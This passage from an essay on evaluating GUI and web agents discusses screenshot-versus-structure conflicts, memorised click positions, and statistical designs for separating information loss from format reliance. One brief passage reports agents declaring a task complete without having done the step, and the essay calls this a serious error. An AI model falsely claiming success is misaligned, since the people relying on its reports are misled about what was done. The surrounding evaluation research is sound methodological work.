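In the pixel-swap condition, the researchers edited the screen instead of the structure. GPT-5.4 followed the screen 35% of the time, not much less than the 45% when they edited the structure. The structure still had the page's original text in the pixel swap, so an agent looking for the original value would do better to follow the structure.

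Suppose an agent misreads text on the screen 7% of the time, and the structure has the wrong text for 1% of elements. Ignoring the rare cases where both are wrong, there are two ways for them to disagree:

screen misread, structure right: 0.07 × 0.99 = 0.0693

screen read correctly, structure wrong: 0.01 × 0.93 = 0.0093

The structure is right in about 88% of these disagreements, so an agent does better by following it. If the structure were wrong for 10% of elements, the screen would be right in about 60% of disagreements. A conflict test edits the structure in every structure-swap probe, but the agent cannot know that conflicts are so common.

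Other experiments suggest that the strength of the evidence matters as well as any general preference for text. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired images with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked models what either the image or the caption showed. Models often favoured one source regardless of which they were asked about, but the favoured source varied by model.

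Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tried to separate the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives it. They showed four small open models an image and a passage that supported different answers to a question. They also blurred the images and replaced words in the passages by varying amounts. Their formula for the model's preference is:

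preference for the text's answer = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + prior

Here e_T and e_V are the evidence from the text and the image, calculated from how far each alone shifts the model's preference. β_T and β_V are the weights the model gives them when it has both, and the prior is its preference with neither. Preferences are log-odds, with positive values favouring the text's answer and negative values the image's.

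On RealworldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B's text evidence was on average 2.88 times as strong as its image evidence before any blurring or word replacement. The model gave text only 0.675 times the weight it gave images, but text still contributed about 1.94 times as much as the image (2.88 × 0.675), and the model tended to follow the text. On scanned documents, the same calculation gives 0.95, and the model tended to follow the image.

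The formula fits well, explaining between 69% and 86% of the variation in preferences for combinations of damage that the researchers hadn't used to set the weights. But the experiment isn't a close match for a web page, where a button's text states the answer in both the screenshot and the structure. In the experiment, the passages stated the answer but the images needed interpretation.

Still, the PFG has the same weakness that Barua and colleagues point out in earlier tests, because it records only whether the model read the image correctly, not how sure it was. Suppose a model is 95% sure of "Reservations" from the image (odds of 19 to 1) and 99.9% sure of "Budget Truck" from the structure (odds of 999 to 1). With equal weights and no prior preference, it should choose "Budget Truck" with about 98% confidence. Researchers could check for such differences by recording the model's confidence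 in its answer from each source separately.

People follow the screen much more often than the models do. When two people received both the screenshot and the structure, each followed the structure on 3% of 120 probes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the task isn't ambiguous. But these people had to pick the value on the screen, while the models had a neutral prompt. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was authoritative, its PFG on web text fell from 0.51 to 0.05. This suggests that GPT-5.4 could usually follow the screen but hadn't been told to.

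A reverse test also shows the models using the structure sensibly. With the target blurred, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B got 54% and 59% right from the image alone, close to guessing. With a correct structure added, they got 95% and 100%.

### When the action decides the answer

An agent's actions can also favour one source. Zhang and colleagues asked models to click a named control, using a screenshot and a list of elements with their text and positions. To make the list conflict with the screenshot, they swapped the text of two elements in the list. How often Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the element with the requested name in the list varied widely with how it had to answer.

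| Form of the answer | Followed the list | Errors without a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 11% | 43% |
| Element ID | 64% | 12% |
| Number in the list | 90% | 4% |
| Text label | 98% | 2% |

The model and the screens were the same throughout, so these differences don't mean the model treated the list as more reliable in some rows. To answer by number from the image, the model has to find the control, estimate its position and match that to a position in the list. Copying the number beside the right words is much easier. With text labels, an agent told to click "Submit" can hardly answer anything else, and the software presumably then looks up "Submit" in the edited list.

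This may explain why telling models to trust the screen barely changed their clicks. In a set of simple web tasks, four open models followed the altered list 93% to 98% of the time without that instruction and 92% to 97% with it. Checking a crop of the chosen element, and searching the other elements for the right control if the crop didn't show it, reduced the rate to between 28% and 43%.

Whatever the cause, one wrong click can make an agent fail the task. In tasks that needed at least two steps, three models failed 97% to 100% of the time after following an altered list on the first step, even though every later observation was accurate. These were short clicking tasks of only a few types, in which a wrong click could be hard to undo.

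### Hiding the target

*Agent-ScanKit* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents click from memory by deliberately removing information. It took steps that an agent had got right and either covered the target on the screen with a black block or erased it by filling its place with colours from the surrounding pixels. A click within 50 pixels of the agent's original click counted as a sign of memory.

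Another test kept the target visible but moved it to a new position by enlarging the quarter of the screen that contained it.

| Agent | Same place, target covered | Same place, target erased | Same place, target enlarged and moved | Drop in success when moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis-8B | 98.8% | 98.7% | 95.6% | 96.2 points |
| Aguvis-7B | 99.5% | 97.2% | 0.7% | 47.0 points |
| GUI-R1-7B | 79.5% | 54.2% | 0.4% | 44.6 points |
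| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 46.0% | 56.0% | 1.3% | 42.9 points |

OS-Genesis-8B and Aguvis-7B look almost the same when the target is hidden, but they differ on the enlarged screens. OS-Genesis-8B kept clicking the old coordinates although the target was visible elsewhere, which is strong evidence that it has memorized positions. Aguvis-7B almost always clicked away from the old coordinates, so it wasn't simply repeating a position, even if it often missed the target.

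An agent can click on a hidden target through reasonable inference. If a black block covers one button in a familiar row, the other buttons show roughly where it must be, and the block marks the spot. GUI-R1-7B clicked the same place much less often when the target was erased without a mark, which suggests that the block was a clue.

Although a small drop in success is a good sign in most reliance tests, Cheng and colleagues treat it as a bad sign here, because an agent that uses the screen properly should often fail when its target is hidden.

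### What to do when the target isn't visible

If an accurate accessibility tree lists the hidden button, the agent should use the tree. If the button may be further down the page or still loading, the agent should scroll or wait. If the rest of the layout makes the position clear and a wrong click would do no harm, a guess may be reasonable. If none of these applies, the agent should stop and report the problem.

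*Agent-ScanKit* has a "reflection score" for sensible reactions to a hidden target, but it doesn't match this list well. The score counts going back, going to the home screen, waiting and declaring the task complete, even though declaring success without having done the step is a serious error. Two agents responded to a covered target by opening a search box or an app's details page, which may be useful exploration but doesn't count towards the score.

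A score for correct behaviour also depends on whether the agent knows that stopping is acceptable. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, gave agents instructions that the screen contradicted, such as to click the red button when every visible button was blue. The correct response was to end the task and report the conflict. GPT-5 did this in only 1.1% of cases. When it was prompted to check whether the instruction was feasible and to stop if it wasn't, the rate rose to 48.4%, while its success on ordinary instructions stayed at 76.2%.

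## How can information loss be separated from reliance in one study?

To separate the two, researchers can set aside the tasks that the new format makes impossible, then compare how much a trained agent and a reference agent lose on the rest. This takes seven steps:

1. List the facts that each task needs.
2. Check that each fact survives the swap.
3. Confirm that a person or a program can solve each task using only the new format.
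4. Match the actions, the length of the observations and the step limit.
5. Run the trained agent and a reference agent in both formats.
6. Repeat the runs with an oracle observation.
7. Compare the results task by task, and report intervals.

The order matters because a mistake in an early step carries through to the final estimate.

In a hypothetical study, an agent trained on screenshots attempts 200 web tasks. It solves 160 with screenshots and 104 with accessibility trees, a raw drop of 28 percentage points.

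### Which tasks are still possible?

For the task "cancel the red orders over $50", the fact list would contain each order's colour, its total, and which "Cancel" button belongs to it. Researchers should write the list before they see any scores. Otherwise, they may look hardest for missing facts in the tasks the agent failed.

Some benchmarks already have a rough version of such a list. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) labels 532 web tasks by the observation they need. Any observation is enough for 451 tasks, 69 need the accessibility tree, and 12 need a screenshot. If the labels are right, replacing trees with screenshots would make 13% of the tasks impossible for every agent.

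A program can search the new format for each listed fact, but it may miss a fact that is expressed differently, such as by the word "overdue" instead of a red row. It also has to search every page needed to solve the task, not only the starting page.

The list may be incomplete, so someone also has to solve the tasks. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, two people independently completed each task, and the researchers removed tasks that remained infeasible or ambiguous. In a study of format swaps, the people solving the tasks should see only the converted version.

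One person's failure doesn't prove that a task is impossible. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 web tasks on normal websites and again on altered versions, for example with a false "Saved" message. Their rules required that a competent user be able to detect each change and work around it. On their first attempt, people still failed about a third of the altered tasks they tried.

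A scripted solver is more consistent than a person, but it can pass without using the information it is shown. Each of the 33 tasks in *ContractBench* (2026) has a scripted solution, and these passed all 330 trial runs. This proves that each task has a winning sequence of actions that the grader accepts. But a script with the right actions stored in advance would pass even if the screen were blank. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) makes a similar point about diagnostic tasks, where a proper solution investigates the system before it answers. For a format swap, the script should work out its answer from the converted observations alone.

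Running a solver also tests the grader. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) separates the condition that success requires the ability being tested from the condition that a pass means success. A swap can break the second condition, for example if the tree writes a price as "USD 50.00" and the grader accepts only "$50".

In the invented study, the solvers find that 40 of the 200 tasks are impossible with the tree.

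| Invented results | Solved from screenshots | Solved from the tree | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent, all 200 tasks | 160 | 104 | 28 points |
| Trained agent, 40 impossible tasks | 32 | 0 | 80 points |
| Trained agent, 160 solvable tasks | 128 | 104 | 15 points |
| Reference agent, 160 solvable tasks | 96 | 80 | 10 points |

Of the 56 tasks that the trained agent lost, 32 had become impossible. On the solvable tasks, its success falls from 80% to 65%. (Subtracting 15 from 28 wouldn't give the information loss, because the two percentages are out of different numbers of tasks.)

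### Equal limits can still be unfair

Both agents should be able to take the same actions with either format. When both formats are text, researchers can also add a condition that pads the shorter one with irrelevant page text, to measure the effect of length alone. Padding has no real equivalent for screenshots, so any effect of length stays in the estimate of extraction difficulty.

Yin and colleagues allow 40 actions on both the normal and the altered website. An equal limit is a sensible default, but it can favour one format. If a task takes 20 actions from a screenshot and 38 from a tree, a limit of 40 leaves the agent 20 spare actions to recover from mistakes with the screenshot and only 2 with the tree. Researchers can set the limit somewhat above the solver's action count in the slower format and report how many runs reached it.

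### From 15 points to five

The reference agent in the invented study is the same model without the training on screenshots. Its success rate on the solvable tasks drops 10 points, from 60% to 50%. Subtracting this drop from the trained agent's, as in the difference in differences used for renamed tools, gives an estimated format reliance of 5 points. The trained agent loses 24 tasks and the reference agent loses 16, so the estimate depends on a difference of eight tasks. If the trained agent lost eight of its tasks only because it ran out of steps, and the reference agent lost none that way, the estimate without those eight tasks would be zero.

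Yin and colleagues made a similar comparison with people. On 140 tasks, the altered websites lowered people's success by 10.0 points on the first attempt and by 5.7 when they repeated the task immediately. The six main agents lost 22.9 points on average over the full set, so the changes were much harder for the agents than for people. But people are a poor reference for a swap to page text, because thousands of lines of text may tire a person without making the task harder for a model.

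The oracle condition can show where the remaining points come from. On the 40 impossible tasks, suppose that adding the missing colours to the tree lets the trained agent solve 30. That supports the decision to exclude them. On the 160 solvable tasks, suppose that both agents get the relevant facts as a short list alongside each format:

| Invented results with the oracle, 160 tasks | Solved from screenshots | Solved from the tree | Drop |
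|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 132 | 116 | 10 points |
| Reference agent | 102 | 94 | 5 points |

With the list, both drops shrink by 5 points, and the difference between the agents stays at 5 points. If the oracle leaks nothing, both agents had trouble finding facts in the tree, and the trained agent's extra loss probably arises later, perhaps when it picks an element from a list.

### How chance could produce the five points

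Totals hide how many tasks changed in each direction. Suppose the trained agent lost 34 of the solvable tasks and gained 10, while the reference agent lost 30 and gained 14. For n tasks, the standard error of each drop is

√(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n

The standard error of the paired difference is √(44 − 24² / 160) / 160, or 4.0 points, for the trained agent and 4.1 points for the reference agent. Treating the two formats' scores as independent would raise the trained agent's to 4.9 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation because agents tend to agree on which questions are hard.

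McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, compares the losses with the gains. If the swap made no difference, a split as uneven as the trained agent's 34 to 10 would occur less than once in a thousand studies, and one as uneven as the reference agent's 30 to 14 would occur about once in 40. So both agents probably got worse.

But the estimate of reliance is the difference between two uncertain drops. If their errors are independent, its standard error is

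√(4.0² + 4.1²) = 5.7 points

The 95% interval runs from about −6 to 16 points, so the data are consistent with no reliance or with three times the estimated amount. The interval is narrower if the same tasks got harder for both agents, which researchers can check by calculating the difference in differences for each task. With the spread assumed here, Miller's sample-size formula shows that detecting a 5-point effect 80% of the time requires about 1,600 solvable tasks.

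### How much do repeated runs help?

Some of that uncertainty comes from random variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of 12 agent configurations ten times on the same 500 coding tasks. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, didn't remove the variation. Scores on a single task can vary far more, as in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another.

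In one of Miller's worked examples, three-quarters of the variance comes from randomness in the answers and the rest from the choice of questions. If the same is true of the invented study, running everything ten times cuts the standard error from 5.7 points to about 3.2, which makes the interval about −1 to 11. Even with unlimited repeats, the margin of error would still be 5.6 points, because a different set of 160 tasks could have given a different result.

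This last source of uncertainty doesn't matter to researchers who want to know only about these 160 tasks. Without it, ten runs give an interval of about 2 to 8, which excludes zero. The same data can therefore support the claim that the agent relies on screenshots in these tasks but not a claim about web tasks in general. Researchers should specify which claim they are making.

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) chose the narrower claim. They rewrote code without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables, and measured whether coding agents could still fix bugs in it. To check the rewrites, they applied each of 14 kinds of rewrite to three projects and ran the projects' test suites. Every test kept its original result. They then ran each of 54 tasks 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions.

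The largest average drop was 6.7 points, and the interval excluded zero in 6 of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. But three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of that drop, so it might have been quite different with other tasks. The results for individual tasks are weaker still, because only 14 of 432 intervals excluded zero, fewer than the 22 or so expected by chance with exact 95% intervals.

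If the versions of a format swap differ in difficulty, running 20 versions once each gives a more precise average than running five versions four times each.

Repeats of one task aren't independent results, though. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) therefore calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's five repeats together. Treating each attempt as independent made the intervals about 1.5 times narrower.

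Tasks built from one template have the same problem. Miyai and colleagues made their 532 tasks from 117 templates. If the 160 invented tasks came from 40 templates, and all four tasks from a template always changed together, the study would have only 40 independent results and its standard error would double to 11.4 points. Real tasks are seldom that alike, but on one reading test Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error.

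The formulas above also assume a fairly large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals with fewer than a few hundred questions, and finds that a Bayesian model built for grouped questions works better. For studies with several agents, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired comparison to more than two models. To estimate reliance, the statistical model needs an interaction term between agent and format, which captures whether the swap affects one agent more than another.

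### When the agents start from different scores

Even with a larger sample, researchers would still have to choose how to compare an agent that starts at 80% with one that starts at 60%. As with the renamed tools, the drop in percentage points and the drop as a share of the starting score give different results, and the change in odds gives a third.

| How the swap's difficulty is assumed to work | Expected score for the trained agent | Actual score | Left for reliance |
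|---|---|---|---|
| It takes away the same number of points | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| It takes away the same share of successes | 66.7% | 65% | 1.7 points |
| It cuts the odds of success by the same factor | 72.7% | 65% | 7.7 points |

In the last row, the reference agent's odds fall by one-third, from 1.5 to 1.0. Applying the same cut to the trained agent lowers its odds from 4 to 2.67, a success rate of 72.7%. Researchers can reduce the disagreement by using a reference agent whose starting score is similar to the trained agent's, or several reference agents with different starting scores.

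Very low scores make the problem worse, because a drop of a few percentage points can be a large share of the agent's successes. When Yin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the page as text, altering the websites cut its success rate from 61.3% to 35.1%, a drop of 26.2 points. When it had only screenshots, the rate fell from 10.2% to 5.6%, a drop of 4.6 points. The agent lost a similar share of its successes in both cases, 43% with text and 45% with screenshots.

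Agents with higher starting scores can also respond differently to the format, as when HTML helped GPT-5.1 but hurt smaller models. The harness can change the response too. In the study by Mahmud and colleagues, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in one harness and 5.5 in another on the same benchmark. A reference agent's drop is therefore a fair guide only if the reference agent runs in the same harness as the trained agent and is about as capable.

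### Errors from choosing the tasks

Keeping only the solvable tasks is safe if the choice doesn't depend on the agents' scores. Dropping every task that no agent solved in the new format violates this condition and can discard some of the best evidence of reliance. Suppose this rule removes ten of the 160 tasks, although a person can solve them in the new format, and that the trained agent had solved eight of the ten from screenshots and the reference agent three. The estimate of reliance then falls from 5 points to 2.

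Keeping impossible tasks by mistake has the opposite effect. If ten of the 160 tasks were impossible, and the trained agent had solved eight of them from screenshots and the reference agent six, the correct estimate would be 4 points. Comparing the two agents removes most of this error because the reference agent loses those tasks too. Without a reference agent, the trained agent's measured drop would be 15 points instead of the correct 10.7.

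Another shortcut is to count only tasks that the agent solved before the change, but this includes tasks it solved by luck, as with the renamed tools. On this measure, Yin and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini failed 68% of the tasks it had solved on the normal websites. Its overall success rate fell by only about 54%, from 33.1% to 15.2%, because it also solved some altered tasks that it had failed in their normal form.

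Removing tasks narrows the conclusion, even if the selection is perfect. The 40 tasks that the invented study removed may be the ones that depend most on how a page looks, and an agent trained on screenshots has probably formed its strongest habits on such tasks. Researchers can add the missing facts to the tree and report those tasks as a separate group.

### Retraining on the new format

Training a copy of the agent on the new format is another way to check whether that format contains the task information. The training tasks have to differ from the test tasks, or the copy may memorize answers. Suppose that in the invented study, a copy trained on trees solves 124 of the 160 tasks, while the original agent solved 104. The trees must then have contained enough information to solve about 20 more tasks.

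If the copy doesn't recover, the information may be missing, but the training may also have been too short, the examples poor, or the model too small. If it does recover, that doesn't separate reliance from extraction difficulty. Another copy needs the same amount of extra training on the old format to account for general gains from training.

Image researchers had the same problem when they tested feature attribution, which ranks the parts of an input by their influence on a model's answer. A common test was to delete the highest-ranked pixels and measure how much accuracy fell. But an image with deleted pixels is unlike anything in the model's training data, so accuracy may fall even if those pixels didn't matter.

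Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It deletes the same share of top-ranked pixels from the training and test images, then trains new models from scratch. They showed why this matters by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each picture:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
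| Original pictures | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, no retraining | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, after retraining | 63.53% |

The damaged pictures still contained enough information for a model to get 63.53% right, so at least 63 of the 76 lost points were not due to missing information.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained model isn't the model the researchers set out to explain. They also point out that accuracy may not fall if the deleted pixels repeat what other pixels show. Similarly, a retrained agent may recover by using a different fact from the one the original agent used.

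Researchers have since used ROAR on other kinds of data. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applies it to recordings of brain activity, with random deletion for comparison.

Later critics questioned what a ROAR score means. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the rankings before deleting any pixels. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the deleted area seems to matter a great deal. When half the pixels in bird photos were deleted without regard to what a model relied on, retrained models scored 71% if the missing pixels were random and 28% if they formed one block.

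A loss that remains after retraining an agent may show what the conversion destroyed, but it is weak evidence of what the original agent was using. The amount of deleted text is also a poor measure of damage, since a thousand words scattered over a page may matter less than one whole table.

### What counts as removing something?

A model's response to the gap itself is called missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of photos and found that a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, shifted towards answers such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", apparently because it was reacting to the pattern of black squares. Retraining on images with missing patches reduced the problem. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, could leave out the removed patches and usually kept their original answer.

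The same choice arises in agent experiments. *Agent-ScanKit*, for example, either covered a button with a black block or erased it. Researchers can remove facts from an observation both ways and check whether the results agree.

Some cases may not need retraining. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) left the model unchanged and fitted a simple linear correction to its output scores. On several medical datasets, this worked about as well as retraining, or better, and they conclude that missingness bias is often superficial.

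That may be true, but their correction learns to reproduce the model's answer to the complete input even when the evidence for that answer is gone, so its success doesn't show that the damaged input still contained the evidence. The method also needs a fixed set of possible answers, and most agents write free text.

### What each control can rule out

In the full design, two agents attempt each task in two formats, with and without the oracle, ten times per condition. The 160 solvable tasks alone take 12,800 runs.

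| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact list and search | Loss of the listed facts | Facts that nobody listed | Manual work on every task |
| Person limited to the new format | An impossible task, if the person succeeds | Why a failed attempt failed, and how hard the format is for models | Paid time for every task |
| Script limited to the new format | An impossible task or a broken grader, if it succeeds | How hard the format is for models | Programming for every template |
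| Matched actions, length and steps | Differences in aiming, reading load or step limit | Side effects of added labels or padding | Extra conditions |
| Reference agent | Difficulty that affects both agents equally | The reference agent's own habits, and the right scale | Twice as many runs |
| Oracle observation | Failure to get the facts, if the drop remains | Whether facts were missing, hard to find or in an unfamiliar form, if the drop shrinks | Accurate records and twice as many runs |
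| Retraining on the new format | Missing information, as far as the agent recovers | Reliance or difficulty, and nearly everything if it doesn't recover | Training, separate tasks and access to the model |
| Paired, repeated runs with intervals | Luck as a likely explanation | Mistakes in any of the other controls | Several times as many runs |
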